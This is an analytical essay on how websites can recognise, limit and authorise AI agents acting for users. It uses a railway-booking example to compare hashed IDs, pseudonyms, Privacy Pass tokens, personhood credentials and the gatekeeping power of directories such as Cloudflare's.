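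The paper bases its remedy on an "Intermediation Principle", under which the business relationship between user and site, and everyone's security duties, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". That means a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent as if that user had visited directly. The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take the work to standards bodies. Rijo notes that Cloudflare didn't name the coalition's members.

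The principle is reasonable for customers a site already knows. It gives much less guidance on a first visit, because there is no relationship to uphold and a person who opens a timetable without an agent doesn't give a name either. It also assumes that the user wants the old relationship to continue, but Ana may use an agent to avoid clicking past hotel offers on her way to the checkout. Cloudflare sells its services to sites, which may explain why it focused on the drawbacks for them.

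### What an errand gives away

Flanagan considers what the same requests reveal about the user. Someone who visits several airline websites shows an interest in flying. An agent might ask for a flight that suits its user's medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets the user to a job interview that the user's current employer mustn't know about. That request reveals the user's health, budget and career plans, and no company involved needs all three.

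Ana's permission has the same problem on a small scale. The railway can see from it that she will pay anything below 200 euros, so a railway that sets fares individually could offer her the 184-euro ticket for 199. Her agent could keep the limit to itself and leave the bank to enforce it. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana's phone would sign a sealed version of her limit, and the agent would prove that 184 is less than the sealed number. The agent could not prove this for a 240-euro fare, so the railway could refuse the order.

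Flanagan is particularly worried about linking, where separate companies combine what they know about one person. If the railway, a clinic and a recruiter all receive the same identifier for Ana, they can piece together the whole story from details that each looked harmless. Giving each site a different identifier makes this harder.

### Cloudflare's hashed user ID

Cloudflare already offers sites an identifier of this kind. When Ana's agent logs in at a site that uses the service, the request passes through Cloudflare's network first. Software there takes the contents of the username field and hashes them into an opaque identifier, as Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, explains. The same username always produces the same identifier at one site and a different one elsewhere. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the product's documentation, doesn't give the formula,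 but a keyed hash would behave like this:

```
keyed_hash(secret for rail.example,  "ana@inbox.example") = 8f31...
keyed_hash(secret for hotel.example, "ana@inbox.example") = c07a...
```

The railway can now block the customer who hoards seats and keep serving everyone else who uses courier.example. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes a dashboard for investigating accounts by these identifiers.

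Anyone could reverse a plain hash of an email address by hashing a long list of known addresses and looking for a match. A secret key prevents outsiders from doing this. The railway can still match 8f31 to Ana's account, because Cloudflare lets it receive the identifier with each request, but this reveals little about Ana since the railway already knows her. Her username also passes through Cloudflare's machines, and whoever holds the secrets could compute her identifier at every site that uses the service. Lee says Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username, and Ana has to rely on that promise.

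The identifier exists only where someone logs in, so it can't distinguish between users of an agent that browses without an account. It is also tied to the account, which a thief may be using. Lee reports that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network used leaked credentials. If a thief's agent logs in as Ana and the railway blocks the identifier, the railway blocks Ana too. The service is also in early access for large customers only, so a small hotel can't use it yet.

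### A different name at every site

An operator could give the railway something similar without a login by sending a pairwise pseudonym, an identifier that a provider computes separately for each pair of user and site. OpenID's login standard has long included pairwise pseudonyms as an option. To create one, courier.example could hash Ana's customer number together with the site's name and a secret, then send the result in a signed header.

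The railway could then ban that pseudonym, limit its requests, or give it every tenth ticket free, all without learning Ana's email address. Courier.example can still match the pseudonyms that two sites hold for her, though the sites themselves can't. This is hard to avoid, because a company that runs all her errands on its own servers already knows which sites it visited for her. None of the techniques described here hides a user from such a company.

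The railway also depends on courier.example's honesty. A dishonest operator could invent a new pseudonym each time the railway blocked one, and a careless operator that accepts throwaway email addresses would let blocked customers sign up again under new pseudonyms. The railway would at least notice a suspicious number of new customers and could block the operator. Pseudonyms protect Ana only until she gives two sites the same card number or delivery address, which may happen within minutes on a shopping trip.

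### Tokens their issuer can't recognise

Privacy Pass lets an issuer who knows Ana sign a token without seeing it, so the issuer can't link the token to her when she spends it. One of the two kinds of token in the standard uses blind RSA signatures. To illustrate with small numbers, suppose the issuer's private number is 7, its public number is 3, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

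1. Ana's phone makes up a random token and hashes it. Suppose the hash is 19.
2. The phone picks a secret mask, 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies 8 by 19 to get 152, which leaves 20. It sends the issuer only the 20.
3. The issuer checks that Ana is a genuine customer. It signs by raising 20 to the seventh power, which leaves 26, and returns that.
4. The phone divides 26 by its mask and gets 13. This is a valid signature on the original 19.
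5. The agent gives the railway the token and the 13. The railway hashes the token, gets 19, and checks that 13 cubed also leaves 19.

The issuer saw 20 and 26, while the railway saw 19 and 13. They can't link the token to the request by comparing these numbers, because a hash of 16 with a mask of 5 would also have produced 20. Any token could have produced that request with the right mask. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, so nobody can work out the private number from the public ones.

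Tokens can still be traced in ways the mathematics doesn't prevent. If the phone fetches a token at 14:02 and the agent spends it at 14:03, the timing may link the two events, so phones should fetch tokens in batches beforehand. An issuer could also secretly sign each customer's tokens with a different key, so phones need a way to check that everyone gets the same key. If courier.example's servers did the masking instead of Ana's phone, courier.example could trace every token.

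The railway can make sure that nobody spends a token twice, and the issuer can limit how many it signs for each customer. But the railway can't ban anyone. If Ana hoards seats today, the railway won't recognize her when she spends another token tomorrow, and the issuer can't tell whose tokens they were.

*Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)* notes that Privacy Pass is already in use and began as a way to spare users of the anonymous Tor browser from constant CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare announced a proposed successor, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), in June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and the shop platform Shopify, but it is still a design. PACT aims to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). People who browse privately or through a VPN currently run into registration walls, block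 pages and repeated CAPTCHAs (Jackson, 2026, *PACT*).

*Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, explains that under PACT, a site that knows a person from logins or past purchases could issue tokens for the person's agent to present elsewhere. Ana's bookshop could in effect vouch for her to the railway without either business learning about the other's customer. Some people with ordinary shopping accounts would surely sell their tokens, and the railway couldn't tell which tokens had been bought.

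### Counting visits and counting people

Each token works only once, so a busy agent needs a large supply. A single anonymous credential with a rate limit can replace that supply, because the holder can use it a fixed number of times. Cloudflare argued in October 2025 for using such credentials to limit bots and agents.

The credential contains a secret number that only Ana's device knows. For each visit, the device computes a tag:

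```
tag = keyed_hash(Ana's secret, "rail.example, 4 December, visit 3")
```

Ana's agent sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof of three facts: a recognised issuer signed a credential containing this secret, the visit number is between 1 and 20, and the tag was computed from the secret and that number. The railway rejects any tag it has already seen that day. For a twenty-first visit, the agent would have to reuse a number, which would produce a repeated tag. The railway can't tell which of the day's tags belong to the same person, so it can enforce the limit of 20 without building a profile.

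If the formula leaves out the date and visit number, Ana has one permanent tag at rail.example and an unrelated one at every other site. Each tag is a pairwise pseudonym that even the issuer can't link, and the railway can ban the one it sees. Her device must give a tag only when the name in the formula matches the site she is visiting. Otherwise the railway and the hotel could both ask for a tag for "travel-ads.example" and receive the same one.

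A ban still achieves little if the banned person can get another credential. A personhood credential is meant to prevent this, because its issuer gives each person only one. The issuer has to check that applicants are distinct people, perhaps using passports or iris scans, and has to cancel the old credential when someone loses the phone that holds it. People without the right documents may not get one. Holders can lend or sell theirs. A mistaken permanent ban would also be hard to escape.

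A personhood credential shows that a distinct person holds it, but not that this person asked the agent for the ticket. PACT would not even show that the holder is distinct, because its issuers would be websites "with strong knowledge of 'personhood'", according to *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox Developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass* (Claburn, 2026). A bookshop may be confident that an account belongs to a real person, but the same person could have accounts at five other shops.

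| | Who can link Ana's visits to different sites | What the railway can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed user ID | Cloudflare, if it broke its promise | Limits and bans on an account |
| Pairwise pseudonym | Whoever assigns it | Limits and bans on a pseudonym |
| Blind-signed token | Nobody, from the token alone | One use of each token |
| Rate-limited credential | Nobody, from the tags alone | A number of visits per day |
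| Personhood credential | Nobody, if devices check the site's name | Limits and bans on a person |

### A timetable, a ticket and a discount

The railway doesn't need to know anything about Ana to show her agent a timetable. If agents overload the server, a rate-limited credential would deal with that.

To sell a ticket, the railway needs to know more, though perhaps less than it usually collects. It needs payment and proof that the order is within the agent's authority. It can send any refund to the original payment method, so it needs a booking number but no name. If the railway prints passengers' names on tickets, it needs Ana's name for that booking, but seats.example doesn't need her name to search for seats.

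Suppose Ana is also entitled to a disability discount. To apply it, the railway must learn that she qualifies, which is sensitive information. A public office could sign a credential containing her name, date of birth and entitlement, and an expiry date. With selective disclosure, another use of zero-knowledge proofs, her agent could prove that the office had signed a current entitlement without revealing who she is or what condition she has. If the agent left her usual pseudonym out of that order, the discount wouldn't become part of her purchase history.

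To stop her from buying discounted tickets for her friends, the railway could limit the number per credential or check eligibility during the journey. Britain's railcards work roughly the second way. Passengers select the discount when they buy and show the card on the train, where an inspector looks at it briefly without recording it in a database.

### The case for stronger identification

Agents strengthen some old arguments for identity checks. They don't tire and can act in parallel, so one dishonest customer can do in an hour work that used to require a gang. People may well misbehave if they risk nothing by it. If 41% of logins use leaked credentials, a site also has reason to want more than a password before it lets software spend money.

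Collecting more proof of identity doesn't always solve these problems. A passport scan at registration wouldn't stop a thief who later logs in with a stolen password, and the stored scan would be more valuable to steal than the password. Loosemore recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These work even when the agent carries no evidence. Loosemore also wants organisations to check a person's instructions without asking for more personal information than they need.

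Knowing that a human is involved is of limited use to a site. Cloudflare wrote in April 2026 that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that sites need to know about intent and behaviour. Instead of identifying visitors who never buy anything, a site could charge them for access. Galilee and colleagues imagine a recipe site that charges agents a fraction of a cent per page. But if an agent paid every site from the same wallet, the wallet's address could become the shared identifier that Flanagan fears.

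Flanagan objects that a site can check authority without learning identity. This holds for a prepaid ticket because the railway is paid before anyone travels. The objection is weaker where the site extends credit or hands over something valuable. A car hire company wants to know whom to pursue if the car doesn't come back, and proof that an anonymous person authorised the booking won't help with that.

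Often the operator can keep the record of who the person is, so the site doesn't have to. The railway deals with a pseudonym, but the operator, courier.example, knows that it belongs to Ana, and a court can order the company to identify her. This gives the railway someone to pursue without putting her name into every request. It fails when Ana runs the agent on her own laptop, because there is no outside operator who can identify her. She would then have to pay in advance, leave a deposit or identify herself for the riskier purchases.

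As these proofs become more private, sites can more easily justify demanding them from everyone. A railway that required a personhood credential to view its timetable would learn almost nothing about Ana, but it would turn away every traveller who couldn't get one.

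## Which designs let a few companies decide whose agents may enter?

A railway could refuse Ana's agent even if she has every credential the railway asks for. It may check the agent's operator, courier.example, against a list that another company keeps, and courier.example may not be on it.

### An open protocol and somebody's list

Web Bot Auth is an open protocol. The company at courier.example can publish a key and sign requests without anyone's permission, and rail.example can check the signatures without paying anyone. But a signature gives the railway only a name. If the railway looks that name up on someone else's list, whoever keeps the list decides whether Ana's agent gets in. Email and web certificates also use open protocols, but a few companies decide whom to accept.

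Background slides for the IETF group standardising Web Bot Auth list two choke points to avoid. One is authorisation, which the slides describe as a problem the web already has. The other is the root of identity, a new choke point that would let some company decide who could have a recognised name. Keys that operators publish on their own domains need no new root of identity, since any domain name will do, but a few companies could still make authorisation decisions for everyone else.

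How much power a design gives to the keeper of a list depends on seven things:

1. Who admits an operator?
2. Who can remove it?
3. Are the grounds public?
4. Can the operator appeal to anyone else?
5. Can a newcomer enter without a contract?
6. Can a site switch to another verifier at low cost?
7. Does the verifier sell services that compete with the ones it judges?

| Design | Who admits and removes | Grounds and appeal | What a newcomer needs | Switching verifier | Competing interests |
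|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published keys | Each site | Up to each site | A domain name | Easy, since anyone can check a signature | None, unless the site has its own agent |
| Cloudflare's directory | Cloudflare | Public grounds, no outside appeal | An account and approval | Hard if Cloudflare also delivers and protects the site | Hosts agents and sells them browsers and payments |
| Open registries | Any registration authority | Public rules, and other authorities to try | A domain name and a registration | Easy if sites accept several registries | Some authorities sell domain names |
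| Payment networks | Each network | Up to the network | Enrolment | Hard for a shop that needs the network's cards | Compete with other ways to pay |
| Attestation | The maker of the device or browser | Up to the maker | Approved hardware or software | Hard, since visitors choose their own devices | Often make their own agents |
| Contracted partners | Each site | The contract, and the courts | A contract | No outside verifier | The site may have its own agent |

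Self-published keys leave the least power with any one company. An operator that one railway rejects can try another, and no third party can shut it out of both. But even a small railway has to judge every operator that seeks access.

### How an agent joins Cloudflare's directory

Many sites let Cloudflare decide which agents may enter. Cloudflare sits in front of about a fifth of all websites, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (PPC Land, 2026). Rijo explains that even if an agent's signature is valid, its operator must register its key directory with Cloudflare before the agent's traffic counts as verified.

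Laxman, in *BotBase for Operators*, describes how registration has worked since 28 August 2026:

1. The operator fills in a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, for which it needs an account.
2. It states what its agent does, how the agent uses what it reads, and whether other people direct it.
3. Software checks that the entry isn't a duplicate, that the agent's user-agent string doesn't overlap with another's, and that the signature or address list works.
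4. If everything is in order, Cloudflare can list the agent immediately. Otherwise its staff take a closer look.

To be "Verified" by Cloudflare, an agent has to identify itself honestly and avoid abusive behaviour, such as ignoring a site's crawling rules. *Verified bots* also lists grounds for removal. Some are precise, such as adding network addresses that other services share. Others, such as having an unpatched vulnerability, could apply to almost any operator at some point. If an organisation breaks the rules repeatedly, Cloudflare may withdraw the status from all its agents at once. A rejected operator can correct its entry and resubmit it, but the rules mention no appeal.

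Verification doesn't guarantee entry either. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that in July 2026 Cloudflare stopped allowing verified bots by default and began letting site owners choose which categories to admit. It still blocks unverified bots by default. Owners can block search crawlers, agents and training crawlers separately, either everywhere or only on pages with advertisements (Cloudflare, 2026). Since 15 September, new domains have blocked agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements.

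Suppose rail.example joins Cloudflare this winter and has a hotel advertisement on its timetable page. Unless someone at the railway changes the default setting, an honest, verified agent can't read the train times. The railway can change it, but many owners of small sites will never look. "Blocked by default" also doesn't stop every bot, because the site has to turn on the relevant protection and Cloudflare has to recognise the bot. DataDome's ten test visitors all got into most of the sites it tried.

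The rules have become clearer. Until August, operators had to email Cloudflare's support staff to learn what had happened to their applications, which the staff judged by internal criteria. In October, Cloudflare's *Verified bots* page still directed rejected operators to support for the reason. By mid-November, according to the page, the reason would appear in the dashboard.

Cloudflare has also dropped a traffic minimum that was hard for small operators to meet. In early 2025, its *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that a bot would show up in Cloudflare's sampled data. An operator whose agents fetched 50 pages a day for each of ten customers would have made 500 requests and failed.

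### Cloudflare's other businesses

Cloudflare sells services to the agents it judges. It hosts agents on its developer platform and rents out remote browsers. In August it announced wallets that will give agents a way to pay and a verifiable identity (Cloudflare (2026)). PPC Land reports that in July Cloudflare began a pilot that gives OpenAI signals from its network. Cloudflare could therefore gain by making access harder for agents that use other companies' services.

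There is no published evidence that it has done so. Lee reports that when Cloudflare opened its category for signed agents in August 2025, its own remote browser joined on the first day, as did Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which sell competing products. Lee also explains that the remote browser didn't qualify as a verified bot under the rules of the time, because customers directed it. Cloudflare's URL scanner did qualify, since Cloudflare directed its traffic.

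A railway that distrusted Cloudflare's judgement could write its own rules and keep using Cloudflare's other services. But only enterprise customers can single out one agent in Cloudflare's directory, while the settings available on every plan apply to whole categories. If the railway left Cloudflare altogether, it would have to find another company to deliver its site's pages and protect the site from attacks, which is a lot of work for the sake of a few agents.

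### Registries, and the companies that sell names

The Agent Name Service (ANS) lets competing registration authorities admit agents. If one authority rejects seats.example, the company can apply to another. This protects newcomers only while sites accept every authority. If most sites accepted just two, those two would decide whose agents may enter, and the sites' choice of authorities would matter more than the open standard.

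People who argue for naming schemes often work for companies that sell names. Sine warns that proprietary systems would confine agents to "private silos" where they work best with preferred shops and payment companies. The concern is reasonable, but Sine's employer, GoDaddy, sells domain names. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes a rival scheme, DNSid, which would tie each agent's identity to an existing domain name. DNSid comes from a division of Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined the division's advisory council in July 2026.

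Both companies would probably sell more domain names if every agent needed one. But a domain name is cheap and doesn't require Cloudflare's approval, so their commercial interest happens to favour a fairly open design.

Claw Times reports that GoDaddy agreed in April to offer Cloudflare's crawler controls to its more than 21 million small-business customers. The partnership also supports open standards for agent identity.

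### Enrolment with Visa or Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard each keep a list too. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains that an agent has to register with a network, which initially hosts the agent's keys in its own directory. A label in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Cloudflare can check these signatures for shops, and it planned a ready-made rule that would let every registered agent past a shop's other bot defences.

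Under that rule, enrolment would matter long before anyone pays. Even if Ana's agent were only comparing fares, or planning to pay by bank transfer, it would get in more easily with a card network's approval. The networks have good reason to be selective, because they handle disputes when purchases go wrong. But they also compete with bank transfers and newer payment systems, so they have little reason to help agents that use those alternatives. A railway unhappy with Visa's choices would find it hard to stop accepting Visa.

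### When the maker of the device vouches

Device attestation gives the decision to the company that made the visitor's device, operating system or browser. The best-known attempt to bring it to the open web was Google's Web Environment Integrity, which Wiser (2023), in *Intent to Prototype*, proposed testing in Chrome. It would have worked roughly like this:

1. A website asks the browser to show that it is running in a trustworthy environment.
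2. The browser passes the request to an attester, such as the maker of the operating system.
3. The attester examines the device and signs a verdict.
4. The website checks the signature and decides whether to serve the visitor.

Mozilla, the browser maker Brave and the EFF objected to Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* argues that it would have ended the open web. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and limited further work to web pages inside Android apps.

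Attestation remained in use after Google dropped Web Environment Integrity. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes a news report that Apple had already shipped an attestation scheme called Private Access Tokens. According to the report, Apple's version was less worrying because Safari has a far smaller share of the browser market than Chrome. Google also offers more limited attestation services, including Play Integrity.

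An operator can't easily keep a signing key secret when its agent runs in Ana's own browser, so a site might use attestation instead. But an agent that clicks through pages in an unmodified copy of Chrome would pass the same test as Ana, so Chrome would have to report when an agent was in control. Google makes both Chrome and the Gemini agent, so it would be vouching for its own agent and for its competitors'. An open-source agent that used a modified browser might fail the test altogether.

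Jackson sees PACT, the token scheme that Cloudflare and the browser makers announced in June, as a return of Google's proposal. Jackson concedes that PACT vouches for a person instead of a device and that the cryptography is sound, but objects that a small group would again decide who is legitimate. When PACT was announced, nobody had settled who could issue tokens. Claburn (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with big browsers*, is less certain. Earlier technical discussions suggested that the developers at Google and Mozilla didn't want to exclude particular hardware or browsers, but Claburn warns that PACT could still become a barrier.

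Jackson also predicts that PACT will drift back towards attestation. If people sell their tokens, issuers will want to limit how many each device can get. To count devices reliably, they will need an identifier that users can't easily reset, and the obvious place for one is the hardware. The prediction is plausible, since Apple's tokens already rely on the security chip in its devices, but PACT isn't finished and its designers could choose other limits.

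### Sites that admit only their partners

A site can also refuse every agent whose operator hasn't signed a contract with it. It then knows whom to bill or sue. Amazon comes close to this approach. It has blocked Perplexity's and Meta's shopping agents while offering its own shopping assistant.

If each operator needed a contract with each site, 100 operators and 1,000 sites would need 100,000 agreements. With one shared list, they would need only 1,100, one for each operator and each site. Nobody will negotiate 100,000 agreements, so sites would sign with the few operators that bring the most customers. In 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* similarly predicted that large companies would buy the access their crawlers needed, while researchers and start-ups would lose theirs.

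### Why a site might want someone else's list

A small railway can't investigate every operator whose agent visits. Even Cloudflare struggled to do this by hand, and Laxman reports that yearly submissions of new bots have grown about sevenfold since 2023. If the railway had to judge operators on its own, it would probably either admit all agents or block them all, and blocking them all would keep out Ana's agent along with the bad ones.

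A shared list also makes it possible to punish abuse. Without one, a dishonest operator could hold seats at a thousand railways, and each railway would have to discover the problem itself. If Cloudflare removes the operator from its directory after a few complaints, every site that relies on the directory benefits. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across more than a fifth of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, add that trust has to build up over time and that the directory can now record bots that behave badly.

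Cloudflare's curated list has probably sped up adoption, because it gave operators a reason to sign requests long before the IETF's working group adopted the draft. Site owners can overrule Cloudflare's defaults, whereas Gmail users have little say over how Google judges a mail server.

This is a convincing case for having lists, but a much weaker one for relying on a single list or for letting whoever maintains it sell services to the agents on it.

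### Who could be shut out

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* approves of the signatures but objects that Cloudflare both decides which agents to approve and controls their access to sites. It argues that if sites recognise only one company's approval, new and specialised agents start at a disadvantage. In *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, positiveblue likewise objects that developers have to ask one vendor for permission to use the web.

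Self-hosted agents are the hardest case. If Ana runs an open-source agent on her own laptop, she would have to publish a key, open a Cloudflare account and register as an operator to be treated like courier.example. Lee and Becker acknowledge part of this problem, writing that their system of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

Jackson, who scans the internet for research and so has a stake in the matter, lists other visitors who might never obtain a token. They include archivists, people who use the anonymous Tor browser and people with old hardware. Jackson's main argument is that an optional token can become compulsory without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a site has 900 honest visitors and 100 abusive ones, and only honest visitors ever carry tokens:

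| Honest visitors with a token | Visitors without one | Share of those who are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 honest, 100 abusive | 11% |
| 50% | 450 honest, 100 abusive | 18% |
| 90% | 90 honest, 100 abusive | 53% |

Honest visitors who still have no token behave as they did before, but the site has more and more reason to suspect them. If each site tightens its rules a little in response, a visitor without a token is eventually excluded from most of the web. The same logic applies to signatures and approved lists. In practice the effect would be weaker, because abusers would also buy tokens and register agents, making these credentials weaker evidence of honesty.

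The consequences of being unknown may also get worse. Lee and Elmore describe a planned option that feeds fake prices or stock levels to suspected malicious bots. If a railway's filter mistook an unlisted agent for a malicious bot, the agent might report the wrong fare to Ana. She would have no idea why, whereas after a refusal she would at least know to look elsewhere.

Some of the harms have already happened. Operators waited for decisions they had no way to track, small operators fell below the traffic minimum, and Amazon kept competing shopping agents out. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, judged the case itself, and removed Perplexity from the verified list. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

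The other harms are predictions. Nobody has shown that independent agents are disappearing because of approved lists, or that Cloudflare, Visa or Mastercard favours its own products when it admits agents. Cloudflare could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many applications it rejects, how large the applicants are and how many agents it removes.

### Several lists instead of one

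The registry format for Web Bot Auth would make competition between lists easier, because anyone can publish a registry, including a consumer group, a railway association or a university. Cloudflare hopes for "an open ecosystem of curators". PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Cloudflare publishes its own list in the format, so a site can use that list on any server.

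Several lists don't automatically solve the problem, because a site has to decide how to combine them. Suppose there are three lists, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of honest operators and wrongly admits 5% of abusive ones, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| The site admits an operator that is on | Honest operators rejected | Abusive operators admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One particular list | 10% | 5% |
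| Any of the three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| All three | 27.1% | About 0.01% |

If an operator needs to be on only one list, almost no honest newcomer is shut out, but an abuser needs to fool only the most careless curator, as with certificate authorities. If an operator must be on all three, each curator has a veto. A railway could accept any list for searches and require a stricter one before letting an agent hold seats without paying. Real lists would differ less than these three, since curators would copy one another's information and make the same mistakes.

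Competition also requires the companies that filter traffic to let customers import lists from other curators. If Cloudflare's customers could choose a different curator as easily as they now choose a category, they could reject Cloudflare's judgement and still use the rest of its service.

### Appeals and portable reputations

Jackson wants many independent token issuers, formal accreditation, and an appeal for anyone refused. The same could apply to directories. Cloudflare has to be able to immediately suspend an agent that is attacking sites, but it could then give its evidence to the operator and let someone outside the company review the decision. The review would need to be quick, because Ana's permission runs out on Friday at 18:00. An appeal that succeeded the following week would not help her, and courier.example might have lost its customers by then.

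An operator would also depend less on any one list if it could take its record elsewhere. For example, rail.example could sign a statement that courier.example's agents had bought 400 tickets, with two disputes, and courier.example could show it to a hotel. Lee and Becker describe trust as something an operator can carry with it, although their proposal concerns passing names through intermediaries, and Cloudflare grants the trusted status. But reputations from strangers are easy to fake. An abuser could set up 50 websites that all praise its agent, so the hotel would have to know which sites were genuine. A railway also might not want to help its competitors find good agents.

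Small operators and individuals might prefer not to build a public record. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (draft, July 2026) is an early attempt to let bots authenticate without identifying themselves. It has had little security analysis.

### A default for unknown agents that sign

The railway could trust an unfamiliar signed agent more than an unsigned one but less than a known customer. It might allow 20 requests a day and prepaid sales, then raise the limit as the operator's record grows. This needs no list or contract, so courier.example could start earning access on its first day.

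An abuser could multiply the limit by registering many domains. At around 10 euros each, 1,000 domains would cost 10,000 euros and allow 20,000 requests a day, though the railway could still block them one by one. That is a lot of money to spend on copying a timetable, but perhaps not on reselling scarce tickets, so the railway would need stricter limits on holding seats than on searching.

Jackson goes further and wants sites to promise never to penalise visitors without tokens. A site under attack couldn't keep that promise, because it has to slow down someone, and visitors it knows nothing about are the obvious choice. A small guaranteed allowance for newcomers is more realistic. If Cloudflare made it the default, it would reach many sites whose owners never change their settings.

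### Duties under competition law

The companies that keep the lists may not adopt these remedies voluntarily. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers for particular services, including search engines, browsers, operating systems and online marketplaces. In 2025 the designated companies included Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, but not Cloudflare, Visa or Mastercard.

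The act requires gatekeepers to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that their own services use. This could help a competing agent if Apple or Google used its control of the device to vouch only for its own agents. The act would do less about Cloudflare's directory, since filtering traffic for websites isn't clearly one of the services it lists. The general ban on abusing a dominant position could apply to a company like Cloudflare, but someone would first have to prove that the company is dominant, and such cases often take years.

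In 2026, regulators have touched on this subject mainly in actions involving Google. In January, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share Android features with competing AI services. That month, the UK's competition authority proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI answers while staying in its search results.

Cloudflare has argued on competition grounds that publishers depend too much on Google search to block its crawler, so they have to let Google use their pages for AI answers too. A small agent operator could similarly argue that it can't do without access to the fifth of the web behind Cloudflare, so it has to accept whatever conditions Cloudflare sets for its directory.
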